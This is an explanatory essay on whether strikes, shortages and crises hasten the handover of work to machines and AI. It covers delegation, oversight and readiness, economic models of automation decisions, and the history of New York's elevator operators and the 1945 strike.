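# When strikes, shortages and crises speed up the handover of work to machines and AI

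## What is handed over, and what normally slows it

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people did before, and it usually spreads slowly. Electric power hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had rebuilt their plants around the production line, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sometimes a strike, a border closure or an epidemic that empties offices seems to shorten the wait, and an employer installs a machine they had been putting off. Economists, historians and safety researchers who have studied such episodes disagree about how often the event caused the change and whether the delay had been useful.

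By 1900 the elevator industry had a car that ran without an operator, but riders who saw nobody at the controls walked out. According to Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, it took more than 50 years and a 1945 strike by New York's operators for the public to get comfortable. In 2020, by contrast, hospitals across the United States used a risk score from the medical-records company Epic before it had been independently evaluated. The score helped them judge which Covid-19 patients would get worse. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) later tested it at a single medical center and found that its high-risk threshold missed most of the patients who deteriorated.

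### Shock, adoption and delegation

A *shock* is a sudden event that makes human labor scarce, expensive or unavailable, such as a strike, a border closure, an epidemic, mass dismissals or a war. The effects of shocks vary. For example, a strike keeps workers away but not customers, while an epidemic can keep both away and make ordinary contact dangerous.

*Adoption* means putting an existing machine or AI system to real use, as distinct from inventing it. Counting users is a poor way to measure it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but the Knight First Amendment Institute puts that use at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank study by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that about 70 percent of euro area firms used some AI in December 2025, but only 7 percent used it significantly.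 So a jump in the number of users after a shock may not mean that a lot of work has moved to machines.

*Delegation*, the part of the handover that matters for safety, means letting a machine or AI system do a task or make a decision that a person did before. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that delegating a job means transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, and that somebody has to answer for the result. The amount of authority transferred varies widely. An automatic elevator has only a few possible actions, while an AI agent (a program that takes a series of steps toward a goal on a user's behalf) works from loose instructions in ordinary language and has to fill in the rest. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that this leaves more room for the agent to depart from what the user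 expected.

Tomašev and colleagues also list features that affect how safe a task is to hand over, and two of them matter directly for rushed handovers. One is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, and the other is reversibility, or how easily someone can undo it. A person can delete a bad email that software has drafted, but can't unsend one it has sent or, without a backup, restore a database it has deleted. A rushed handover of work that is easy to check and undo will mostly cause some annoyance.

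### Oversight, control and readiness

*Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity in which particular people are assigned to monitor the system and step in, and succeed if harm becomes rarer and less severe.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. *Control* happens before or during use and prevents failures. Examples are the dose limits programmed into a hospital infusion pump and a person who can halt the machine while it runs. *Oversight*, in the paper's narrower sense, happens afterwards or at the level of management and law, and includes auditing logs, hearing appeals and making someone pay for damage. It finds failures, repairs some of them and gives people a reason to avoid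 the next, but it cannot prevent failures without control. For example, an alarm that flags strange behavior is useful only if someone can act on it, and acting on it is control.

Most people, and most laws, use "oversight" for both. The wide sense is convenient and does no harm so long as one keeps asking whether the people in charge could have stopped the system or could only read about it later. (Sometimes later is fine. Banks catch some fraud after the fact and reverse the transaction.)

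Some systems also can't be handled well by either control or oversight. Harm may arrive faster than a person can react, or nobody may understand the system well enough to recognize a failure. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software. Developers can test the changes, but watching them go in achieves little because even the developers often don't know what a change will do. A safeguard can also lapse when a system's use changes. If the safety plan for a self-driving car relies on someone inside taking the wheel when heavy rain blinds the sensors, it won't work when the car carries only children. A shock can easily have the same effect by pushing a system into a kind or volume of work that its supervision wasn't designed for.

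Having a person in the process does not guarantee meaningful oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who merely rubber-stamps a system's outputs provides none, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organization makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (knowledge of what is going on), self-control (the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

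A labor shock strains most of these at once. The missing workers may be the experienced ones, and those who remain have more to watch. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term *span of control*, the number of subordinates one manager can handle, and apply it to the number of AI agents one expert can watch without too much fatigue or too many errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight a use of AI needs and the oversight it gets. It widens when overseers leave, but also when they all stay and the software takes on more dangerous work. Measuring the gap is a separate and harder problem.

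The last term, *readiness*, means that someone has shown that a system works safely enough for the use in question. A good system isn't ready if nobody has checked it, and a check in one setting may not show that it works in another. Epic also makes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests and then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In testing, then, the model had been drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Health care AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

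### A needless wait or a protection

People may hold back from using an available machine because they don't trust it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people come to rely on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. The review focuses on whether trust matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Some paper-mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a malfunctioning navigation system and left it alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, had already called relying on automation too much *misuse*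 and neglecting it *disuse*.

Across a whole industry, the handover can be slow for two different reasons. In a *trust-limited delay*, the system is ready but people do not yet trust it. In a *readiness-limited delay*, the system is not yet good or safe enough, and the delay protects the people it would hurt. The two look identical from outside, because in both the machine exists and few people use it. A shock makes people use the machine in either case, which removes a needless wait if the delay was trust-limited but removes a protection if it was readiness-limited.

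It is hard to tell a lack of trust from a lack of readiness at the time, because distrust is often evidence that a machine isn't ready. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews research in which employees stay reluctant to use AI tools that measurably help, partly out of what psychologists call algorithm aversion, which suggests a lack of trust. The same review notes that judges and air traffic controllers worry about reliability, losing skills and who carries the responsibility, which are reasonable questions about readiness. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms. An operator who ignores an alarm that is usually wrong is responding to a real fault in it.

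Parasuraman and Riley also use the term *abuse* for automating a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. The term describes the risk in a shock rather well, since a manager with no staff on Monday morning is thinking about getting that day's work done and may overlook those effects.

A lot of delay comes from something other than distrust or simple unreadiness. AT&T took decades to replace its switchboard operators with automatic exchanges, and no one thinks callers' nervousness was the main reason. Ferrando and colleagues asked euro area firms what kept them from using AI, or from using it more. The most common answer was a lack of skills, at 25 percent, followed by incompatible systems and worries about data, privacy and ethics, at 19 percent each. Sixteen percent saw no use for AI, 13 percent distrusted its results and 9 percent thought it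 cost more than it would bring in.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gets much higher percentages because it asks a different question of a different group. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that among firms that had at some point considered AI, about one in nine, 70 percent cited missing expertise in 2025, 54 percent unclear legal consequences and 53 percent data protection, while 18 percent said AI was not useful. Firms could give several reasons. Fewer than 8 percent of all firms in the survey's scope cited missing expertise.

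Neither survey sorts its answers into trust and readiness, and missing skills could count as either. A firm with nobody able to run an AI system is losing time. It also has nobody able to notice when the system goes wrong, so the system isn't ready for that firm, however well it has worked elsewhere. Legal uncertainty could also count as either, and the law can change. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council voted to defer the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

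*AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety concerns greatly slow the adoption of AI for decisions with serious consequences. Complex models are hard to test under every condition they will meet. An earlier survey by the same researchers covered about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The essay predicts that safety concerns will continue to slow adoption, partly because regulators enforce safety requirements. The Covid-19 risk score is a reason to doubt that this always happens in an emergency.

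### Three questions for every case

Showing that a shock sped up adoption requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which popular stories usually leave out. Henn traces the near-disappearance of elevator operators to the elevator strike, which led building owners to demand change. This may be right, but Henn offers no city without a strike for comparison. Sometimes a shock only brings forward by a year or two a change that was coming anyway, which is still an effect but a much smaller one than the story suggests.

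*Was the system ready?* The answer has to depend on what people could have known when they decided to use it. If nobody had tested a system and it happened to work, that was luck, and we can learn little from it about the next one. It also helps to ask who tested the system and for what kind of use.

After the shock, people can reverse the change, as YouTube partly did after handing more of its moderation to software in 2020, or they can keep the machine. They may keep it because the shock worked as a *forced trial*, in which people who couldn't work the usual way used the alternative and found that they preferred it. They may also keep it because of *lock-in*, when the money is already spent or the people who did the work have gone. Continued use alone therefore doesn't show that the change was a good one. Lock-in does the most damage where the system wasn't ready, because the workers who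 left could have taken the job back and were also best placed to see what was going wrong.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Economists can use theory to identify conditions under which a temporary disruption should have a permanent effect, for instance when a machine costs a lot to install and little to keep running, but not how often those conditions hold.

Case histories show the order of events and the decision-makers' motives, which datasets don't record very well. But people retell the strikes that were followed by automation and forget the rest, so even a long list of cases is little help in estimating how likely automation is to follow a strike.

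Natural experiments give the best evidence of what would have happened without a shock. A researcher finds a shock that hit some places and spared others for reasons unrelated to their plans for machines, then compares the two groups afterwards. The result depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, and it may not apply to other times or technologies. These studies also tend to measure how many machines people bought, which doesn't show whether the machines were safe.

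Broader statistical studies cover many firms or countries, so they give a better idea of what is typical. However, cause and effect can be reversed in them, as when a company's plan to automate provokes a strike. Surveys such as that of Ferrando and colleagues are also limited because firms report on themselves at a single point in time. The association Ferrando and colleagues found between AI use and expected employment growth could mean that AI leads firms to hire or that growing firms buy AI.

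Systems rushed into use provide the most direct evidence on readiness, because someone eventually compares their outputs with what happened. But Manheim and Homewood point out that firms have incentives not to look very hard, so the known failures are a lower bound on the total. Audits of these systems also don't show how quickly they would have been adopted without the emergency, or how badly the overstretched staff would have done without them.

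Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of time pressure by randomly giving people more or less time to check a machine's work. But the participants know that nobody will die from their mistakes, and they usually take part for only an hour or so, whereas real overseers get tired and bored over months. The size of an effect in the laboratory is therefore a rough guide at best to its size in a control room.

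Forecasts about AI are the weakest of these, but a question about the future can't be answered without them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two camps. One points to how quickly people took up ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, and expects capable systems to help with their own installation. The other expects regulation, liability and the slow reorganization of firms to delay adoption however capable the systems become. Present data fit both views, since the lack of visible economic effects could mean that integration is slow or that a boom is in its early stages and its gains will arrive later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds experts similarly split on whether the lag between what AI can do and where people use it will close soon. It notes that governments that write rules for rapid deployment may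 act too early, while those that assume slow adoption may fail to manage the risks.

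## Economic theory: why a disruption can tip the decision to automate

In its simplest form, the decision to automate compares two costs. Suppose a person doing a job costs 100 a year, counting wages and the person's own mistakes. A machine that could do the job costs 80 a year, which covers a yearly share of the purchase price plus power and repairs. Someone has to check its work, at a cost of 10, and the owner expects its errors to cost another 20. The total is 110, so the owner keeps the person. (These figures are invented, and so are the later ones about the same owner.)

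A shock can make workers more expensive, change what a firm knows about the machine, or change what it would cost to go back to using workers later.

### When scarce labor favors machines

The oldest argument is about price. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks called a change in the relative prices of labor and other inputs "a spur to invention", directed at saving whatever had become expensive. Historians have also applied the idea to the adoption of machines. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) recounts Robert Allen's explanation of why the spinning jenny spread quickly in 18th-century Britain but slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant it saved less money. In the example, a shortage that pushes the cost of the person above 110 makes the machine the better buy.

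Scarcity doesn't always work this way. With fewer workers there are fewer people to use a new machine, and firms that pay higher wages have less profit to spend on it. Acemoglu shows that the outcome depends on how a technology affects the *marginal product of labor*, the extra output that one more worker adds. Scarcity encourages strongly labor-saving technology, whose improvement lowers that extra output, and discourages strongly labor-complementary technology, whose improvement raises it.

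Suppose output G depends on the amount of labor L and the level of technology θ, and technology costs C(θ). Whoever chooses the technology raises θ until the last improvement adds as much to output as to cost. If the technology is labor saving, the cross-derivative ∂²G/∂L∂θ is negative, so an improvement adds more to output when there are fewer workers. When L falls, the last improvement therefore adds more to output than to cost, and θ rises until the added output and added cost are equal again. If the cross-derivative is positive, a fall in L lowers θ.

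In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, a higher θ means that more tasks shift from workers to machines. At the market wage of 4, θ is 0.75. A minimum wage of 5 raises θ to 0.8 and cuts employment by nearly half. Total output can rise or fall, depending on the other assumptions.

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2020), which studies the effects of the sudden end of the bracero farm-labor program in 1964, contrasts a tomato harvester with a new fertilizer. The harvester lets a farm pick the same crop with fewer people, while the fertilizer produces a bigger crop with the same people and land. In San's model of machines that replace workers, nobody will pay more for a machine than for the worker it replaces, so a higher wage lets the inventor charge more. This holds only in a middle range of labor supply. If labor is very plentiful, the wage is lower than the cost of making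 the machine, and nobody invents it. If labor is very scarce, the wage no longer limits the machine's price, so further scarcity doesn't raise it.

Many standard models of economic growth assume that technology makes each worker more productive, and in those models labor scarcity slows adoption. In models where machines take over tasks from people, scarcity tends to speed adoption up. An automatic elevator clearly takes over a task, but AI can either take over tasks or make workers more productive. A hospital that has lost its nurses may want a system that does part of their job, and it has less use for one that helps each nurse work faster.

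The price argument implies that if markets are competitive and firms don't learn from each other's technology, a firm that automates because labor has become scarce was right not to do so earlier. The shock did not correct a mistake. Acemoglu makes this point about 19th-century America, whose machines would have lowered net output in Britain, where labor was less scarce. On this account, distrust and unreadiness would not explain the British delay. Firms can adopt too little technology if they benefit from one another's knowledge or if the technology's supplier has market power, and scarcity can then push them toward a better outcome.

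The price of labor alone can't explain much about why short shocks lead firms to automate. A machine may last ten years, and a two-week strike hardly changes what labor will cost over that time.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

A strike can have a longer effect if it leads the owner to expect another one. Once a firm has paid for a factory, it can't get all its money back if the workers stop production, so they can demand more than they could have before the firm invested. Economists call this problem *holdup*. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that it makes capital cost a firm more than its purchase price, by an amount that grows with union power. Beyond a certain point, more power leaves the union worse off as well.

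Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, applies the argument to robots. Firms first pay for their equipment, then hire workers and bargain over wages. The wage is

w = β[R − K(1 − σ)],

where R is revenue, K is the cost of the equipment, β is the workers' bargaining power and σ is the share of K that the firm loses if production stops. Take a firm with revenue of 200, equipment costing 100, and workers with a β of one half. If the firm could recover the whole cost of the equipment, the two sides would split the remaining 100, and the firm would make a profit of 50. If it could recover nothing, they would split the full 200. The wage would be 100 and the firm would only break even.

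In the model, firms buy more robots when their workers have strong bargaining power, because robots don't bargain. They also buy less of the equipment that needs people to run it. Both effects are larger when more of the investment is sunk, a pattern that Presidente also finds in cross-country data on industrial robots.

Suppose the owner in the example now faces a 15 percent chance each year of a stoppage costing 100. This adds 15 to the expected cost of employing the person, bringing it to 115, so the owner buys the machine at 110, even though it is no more reliable than when the owner turned it down.

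Firms can take years to respond to a disruption by automating. Caballero and Hammour (1998), in *Jobless growth*, argue that workers gain at first because a firm can't redesign a plant it has already built, and that firms later choose technology that needs fewer workers. In France, where a general strike in May 1968 began a long run of gains for labor, workers' share of business income rose from about 67 percent to 72 percent and then fell to 62 percent. The oil shocks and high interest rates of those years make it hard to know how much of this came from bargaining. But if the argument is right, studies that cover only the year after a strike will miss some of the resulting automation.

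Holdup doesn't have to lead to automation. *Unions and investment in intangible capital* (Cardullo and Sulis, 2023) reviews research in which firms respond to strong unions by investing less overall. It also explains that long contracts and repeated dealings give both sides a reason not to exploit each other. In a business-cycle model, Leduc and Liu (2024) find that the threat of automation alone weakens workers in wage negotiations. An owner who is able to automate may therefore get a no-strike agreement without buying the machine.

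The argument also assumes that automating doesn't give a new party, such as the machine's supplier, similar power over the firm. Presidente thinks industrial robots are fairly safe in this respect because firms can reprogram, rent or resell them. It's less clear that an AI system built around one firm's records and procedures is safe, because its supplier could raise the price once the staff have gone.

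### What a forced trial can teach

The owner's figure of 20 for errors is a guess. Suppose it averages two possibilities: a four in seven chance that errors will cost 5 and a three in seven chance that they will cost 40. A trial would show which is right. If errors cost 5, the machine's total is 95 and the owner saves 5 a year by switching. If they cost 40, the owner keeps the person and saves nothing. The expected saving is a little under 3 a year, so a trial costing 30 would take more than ten years to pay for itself. Other employers would benefit from the result, but they have no reason to share the cost.

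A shock can force people and firms to try an alternative they would not otherwise have tested. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, argue that a strike that closed part of the London Underground did this for commuters, many of whom had not been taking their best route. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, estimate that the experiments the pandemic forced on workers and firms account for over 90 percent of the lasting rise in working from home. *Evolution of Work From Home* (2023) adds that suppliers, customers and producers were all experimenting at once, which gave them information that was hard or impossible to get before. A firm that sent its staff home in 2018 would have learned little about how remote work goes when its clients are also at home.

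Neither case involves a machine replacing anybody, and in both the people running the trial could see most of the results. A commuter, for example, knows when the train gets in. The owner of a machine learns about its errors only if someone checks its work or the people it harms complain, so a forced trial without checking can make the owner more confident in the machine without providing any more information about how well it works.

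### Why the machine stays

Suppose the strike threat passes and the machine's errors turn out to cost 5. The machine's total cost is then 95, against 100 for the person, so keeping it is the right decision. A lack of trust in the machine had delayed automation unnecessarily, and the strike threat ended that delay.

Now suppose the errors cost 40. The total is 130, so buying the machine was a mistake. But if 50 of the machine's 80 is sunk, the owner has already spent it or owes it whatever happens. Switching the machine off would save only the remaining 30, plus 10 for checking and 40 for errors, or 80 in total. A person would cost 100, so the owner keeps the machine in this case too. By then, keeping it is the right decision, provided the 40 covers all the harm. Whether the machine outlasts the strike therefore doesn't show whether its errors cost 5 or 40.

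The owner therefore gains little at first from what the forced trial revealed, because the machine stays whatever the errors cost. The information becomes useful when the machine wears out. A new one would cost 130 a year in all, compared with 100 for a person, so the owner should go back to a person. But by then the people who knew the job may have retired or moved on. If finding and training replacements adds 35 a year, a person costs 135, and the owner buys another machine despite its errors.

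Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause *hysteresis*. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (2025) describes it for firms whose risks arrive in clusters. Such firms may automate during a bad spell and then delay reversing the change, partly because switching is costly and partly because they remain uncertain about the next one.

A firm may stay automated even when it could easily switch back. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI agent costs less than a person after allowing for risk, a cost-minimizing firm won't go back, even if switching costs are negligible, so long as the person's cost stays the same. Better-trained people, riskier AI or new regulation could still reverse the decision. The result is reassuring only if the firm's cost of risk includes the harm to everybody else.

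### When other people pay for the errors

So far the owner has paid for every error. Suppose instead that the owner bears a fifth of the cost, and patients, passengers or job applicants bear the rest. The owner's expected cost of errors falls from 20 to 4, and the machine's total cost to the owner falls from 110 to 94. The owner now buys the machine even without a strike, although its total cost to everyone is still 110.

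Checking is the next thing to go. Suppose that the errors cost 40 with checking and 80 without it, and that the owner has already sunk the 50. Each year the costs are then:

| | Cost to the owner | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with checking | 30 + 10 + 8 = 48 | 30 + 10 + 40 = 80 |
| Machine without checking | 30 + 16 = 46 | 30 + 80 = 110 |
| Person | 100 | 100 |

Dropping the checks saves the owner 10 and adds 8 to the owner's share of the errors, a net gain of 2, while everyone else pays 32 more. With the checks, the machine was worth keeping once the 50 had been spent. Without them, a person would be cheaper overall, but the owner has no financial reason to switch. An owner who paid for all the errors would keep the checks, because dropping them would save 10 and cost 40.

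An owner can also drop the checks by mistake. If the owner assumes that errors will stay at 20 without checks, they will put the machine's total at 100, the same as the person's, and will be unable to discover that the assumption was wrong.

Liability would help if it made the owner pay for the whole harm, but someone would first have to trace the errors to the machine.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same gap between private and shared costs, but here the cost is lost demand, because workers who lose their jobs spend less. Each of N similar firms bears only 1/N of the demand lost through its own layoffs, so more competition makes the problem worse. In one illustrative example with very many firms, they automate at twice the rate they would choose together.

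Faster automation can also harm society as a whole. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy that eventually automates the same amount of work whether it does so quickly or slowly. Displaced workers have to retrain, but only a limited number can do so each year. When adoption speeds up, they wait longer to retrain and more of them give up. In the model, shortening the main phase of adoption from 14.6 years to 4.4 raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good from 8 to 26 percent.

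At the peak of the slower transition, one more displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. An employer who ignores that cost may automate too early, even if the same automation would have been fine later. These results depend on guesses about retraining capacity, and they change a lot if that capacity is halved or doubled.

Levy Yeyati applies the idea of finite adjustment capacity to workers, but it also applies in one respect to oversight. Inspectors, auditors and experienced staff who can judge a machine's work are limited in number and take time to train, so if many firms automate in the same month, they compete for the same people. The retraining figures don't show how large this effect would be.

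### Why a shock can delay automation

A strike or an epidemic costs a firm revenue just when it might want to buy machines. Presidente lists credit constraints among the known obstacles to adopting technology, though they don't seem to explain why the United States uses fewer robots than most rich countries. In the example, if a worried lender charges more interest, raising the machine's cost from 80 to 90, the machine's total cost becomes 120. That is more than the 115 for a worker who might strike, so the owner doesn't buy the machine.

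Uncertainty about how long the threat of disruption will last gives an owner a reason to wait before automating. Suppose a machine costs 110 a year, while a person costs 115 as long as the threat lasts and 100 once it ends, and there is an even chance that it ends after the first year. Buying now saves 5 in the first year. In each later year it saves 5 if the threat persists, but loses 10 if the threat has ended, because the owner is stuck with the machine. That is an average loss of 2.5 a year. An owner who waits a year and buys only if the threat persists gives up the first year's saving but gains an average of 2.5 in each later year. Waiting is therefore better if the machine lasts more than two years, leaving out anything the owner might learn from using it. So a shock that everyone expects to be short may produce little automation, even if it is severe.

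Rapid progress in AI can strengthen the case for waiting. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares a firm's options of installing a system now, running a limited pilot, or waiting. Installing costs money that the firm can't recover, and the installed system captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements. A firm that waits can decline the improved technology if it isn't good enough. Greater uncertainty about future AI therefore raises the value of waiting and of a pilot, but doesn't change the value of installing now if expected progress stays the same.

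Faster expected progress can also delay installation. In the simplest case, where a firm learns nothing from running the system, this happens if the probability that installing later will be profitable is greater than ρ, the share of future gains that an installed system can take in. For example, if that share is a fifth and there's a 60 percent chance that installing later will be profitable, news of faster progress makes installing now less attractive relative to waiting.

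A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari's model leaves out competition and limits on borrowing, both of which a shock can change. It also leaves out emergencies, such as when a hospital has no staff tonight and can't wait for next year's technology.

The last obstacle is the firm's own capability, which includes its data, its procedures and its ability to evaluate results. In Tewari's model, the yearly gain from AI is A × k × m, where A is the importance of the task, k is the firm's capability and m is the quality of the available AI. Because the terms multiply, a firm with a very low k gains little even from excellent AI, and it can't raise k just by waiting for better models. A shock leaves no time for the kind of rebuilding that electric power required. It may also lower k, because workers who leave take much of their knowledge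 of the job with them.

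## Case histories: elevators, cotton mills, telephone exchanges and air traffic control

Miller (2026) writes in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* that everyone who talks about automated vehicles eventually brings up the elevator. Miller, a transport writer, used to tell the story too, but after looking into it no longer thinks it is quite true.

### The New York elevator strike

In the usual story, driverless elevators existed by 1900, and only riders' fear held them back until about 15,000 of New York's elevator operators went on strike in late September 1945. According to Henn, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes. Manufacturers then ran advertisements showing children pushing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. People got used to driverless elevators, and the operators' jobs disappeared.

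The elevator of 1900 couldn't have done the operators' work, and the evidence that the strike led owners to buy automatic cars is thin. This weakens the claim that the delay was trust-limited and that the strike ended a needless wait.

### What automatic elevators could do before 1950

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with push-button designs from the 1880s and 1890s. In 1886 the Boston engineer John Clark applied for a patent on a car with two buttons, up and down, which the rider had to hold down until the car arrived. Andrew Coyle's design of 1891 had a button for each floor and needed only one push. A switch under the car's floor disabled the call buttons on the landings while anyone was aboard. This kept others from taking over the car but limited the elevator to one person or party at a time. Cyprien Mailloux,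 who patented another system in 1895, had private houses particularly in mind.

Gray describes eight things a rider had to do, including opening and closing the doors both when getting in and when getting out. The car stopped reliably level with the floor only at fairly low speeds. Such an elevator was fine in a house or a small apartment building, but it would have been close to useless in an office tower at nine in the morning.

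Otis, the elevator manufacturer, worked on these faults in the early 1920s. New leveling gear let fast cars stop accurately, and in 1925 the engineers David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson filed patents on three versions of a system that answered calls automatically. According to Elevator World, two kept an operator to start the car and work the doors. The third, which had no operator, picked up everyone going the same way, sent only one car to each call and brought in more cars as demand rose.

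Otis began marketing its new system in 1926, and promoters of the operatorless version emphasized the savings. An apartment house with two elevators running around the clock needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. Promoters also complained that operators loafed in the hallways and forgot to stop at floors. So landlords could buy the machine, and had a financial reason to, almost twenty years before the strike.

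Building owners generally didn't put push-button elevators in busy buildings. Riders still had to work the doors by hand. Otis already sold power doors for cars with operators, but Gray suggests these may have been too crude to be safe with no operator present. Some owners compromised with "dual control", which meant an operator at rush hour and push buttons the rest of the day.

Operators in busy buildings also made decisions. Charles Lerch, an elevator engineer who had once worked for Otis, explained in a 1953 patent application that an operator with a full car could skip the remaining calls. An automatic car had to detect that it was full, and Lerch thought the weight sensors then in use did this badly. He proposed spring-mounted floor panels that would measure how much of the floor people were standing on, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*.

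The remaining technology for operatorless elevators arrived around 1950. *The Evolution of Elevators* (Nichols, 2018), a short history by an Otis engineer, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. A New Orleans office building opened in October 1950 with four of the new Otis cars, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011). When one car left the ground floor, another came down from the top to replace it. Otis also installed a system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois. According to Time's *Goods & Services* column, Otis said the system made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time and cost only 2½ percent more to install than cars with operators.

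Some people in the trade still had doubts. In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, wrote in a patent application that operatorless elevators were not practical in office buildings with heavy traffic. He wanted to put a television camera in each car and have operators run the elevators from a console in the lobby.

Until about 1950, then, office towers lacked driverless elevators mostly because the technology wasn't ready. Nobody was selling a driverless system for them, so riders' nervousness can't explain why owners didn't buy one. Miller counts 25 years between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower to use one, which fits Otis's patents of 1925 and the Dallas building.

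### What the strike changed

Miller concludes that the strike did not close the gap and that four "ordinary forces" had to come together first. Several facts support the first conclusion.

Office buildings in Dallas, New Orleans and Evanston, far from the New York picket lines, were the first to install automatic elevators. If fear of another New York strike drove sales, buildings in New York should have been the first to install them.

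The operators' jobs also lasted too long for the 1945 strike to explain their loss. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a repost of a November 1963 news story, quotes figures from Thomas Shortman, the president of the building workers' union. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. These are a union leader's round numbers, and they don't cover 1945 to 1950, so there may have been an earlier drop. But the steep fall, about 1,900 jobs a year, came after manufacturers had automatic elevators to sell to office buildings.

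In 1963, 18 years after the strike, the Empire State Building still had 100 operators running its 74 elevators. Its managers planned to have 58 automatic cars by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and to dismiss 65 operators. This was an ordinary investment decision. They expected to make the money back within five years, which implies that each of those operators cost them at least $6,000 a year.

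That conversion cost about $34,000 per elevator because the owners had to replace working equipment. In a new building, going without operators added 2½ percent to the installation bill. One would therefore expect automatic elevators to spread with new construction, but for a long time there was little of it. The New Orleans building began a boom in office construction after two decades of almost none. If other cities were similar, few owners were ordering any office elevators for much of Miller's 25 years.

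New York had an earlier elevator strike in April 1920, when the operators' union, which claimed more than 17,000 members, walked out. The newspaper report *Elevator Men Quit, N. Y. Climbs Stairs* describes building owners trying to recruit the women who had run the cars during the First World War. Some tenants ran the elevators themselves, and several people died in accidents in cars without trained operators. Within about a week more than 5,000 operators were back at work under new agreements. The owners turned to other people because they had no machine for the job, and the deaths suggest that riders were right at the time to want a trained operator on board.

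The 1945 strike was short too. On its fifth day the federal War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to a cable in the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945). It was so damaging because other workers respected the operators' picket lines. In a thesis on the strike, Parziale (2021) argues that employers saw this kind of solidarity as a grave threat and responded by securing the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted sympathy strikes and secondary boycotts. The act became law in 1947, so owners who feared another such strike already had some legal protection three years before Otis could sell them an automatic elevator for an office tower.

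The 1945 strike may still have brought the change forward, perhaps by a few years. Otis sold elevators all over the country, and New York was a huge market. Automatic doors and the first self-service offices came within five years of the strike, and angry owners may have encouraged manufacturers to finish a product that had been half ready since 1925. Owners who remembered the strike may also have switched sooner once they could. Shortman's figures cover only New York, so they can't settle the matter.

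### Winning the riders over

Once automatic elevators were ready, riders' fear slowed their adoption. In 1954 Westinghouse installed ten in the new National Distillers Building in New York and gave one of them a recorded voice, the "Phantom Voice". It asked passengers to press a button for their floor and told them to let go of the door if they held it. If the car broke down, it told them that a protective device had stopped the car and that they should ring for the engineer. Otis introduced a similar system, Elevoice, the following year.

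Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker article from the time that explains what these voices were for. Most elevators going into big new buildings could run themselves, but owners kept paying operators to run them until they thought the tenants were brave enough to push their own buttons. The owners then planned to dismiss the operators and turn off the voice. Distrust did delay the handover, but that delay began around 1950 rather than in 1900.

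The red stop button and the emergency phone calmed riders and also gave them control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, because anyone on board could halt the car and reach a person who could help. A soothing voice would have calmed riders just as well in an elevator with dangerous doors.

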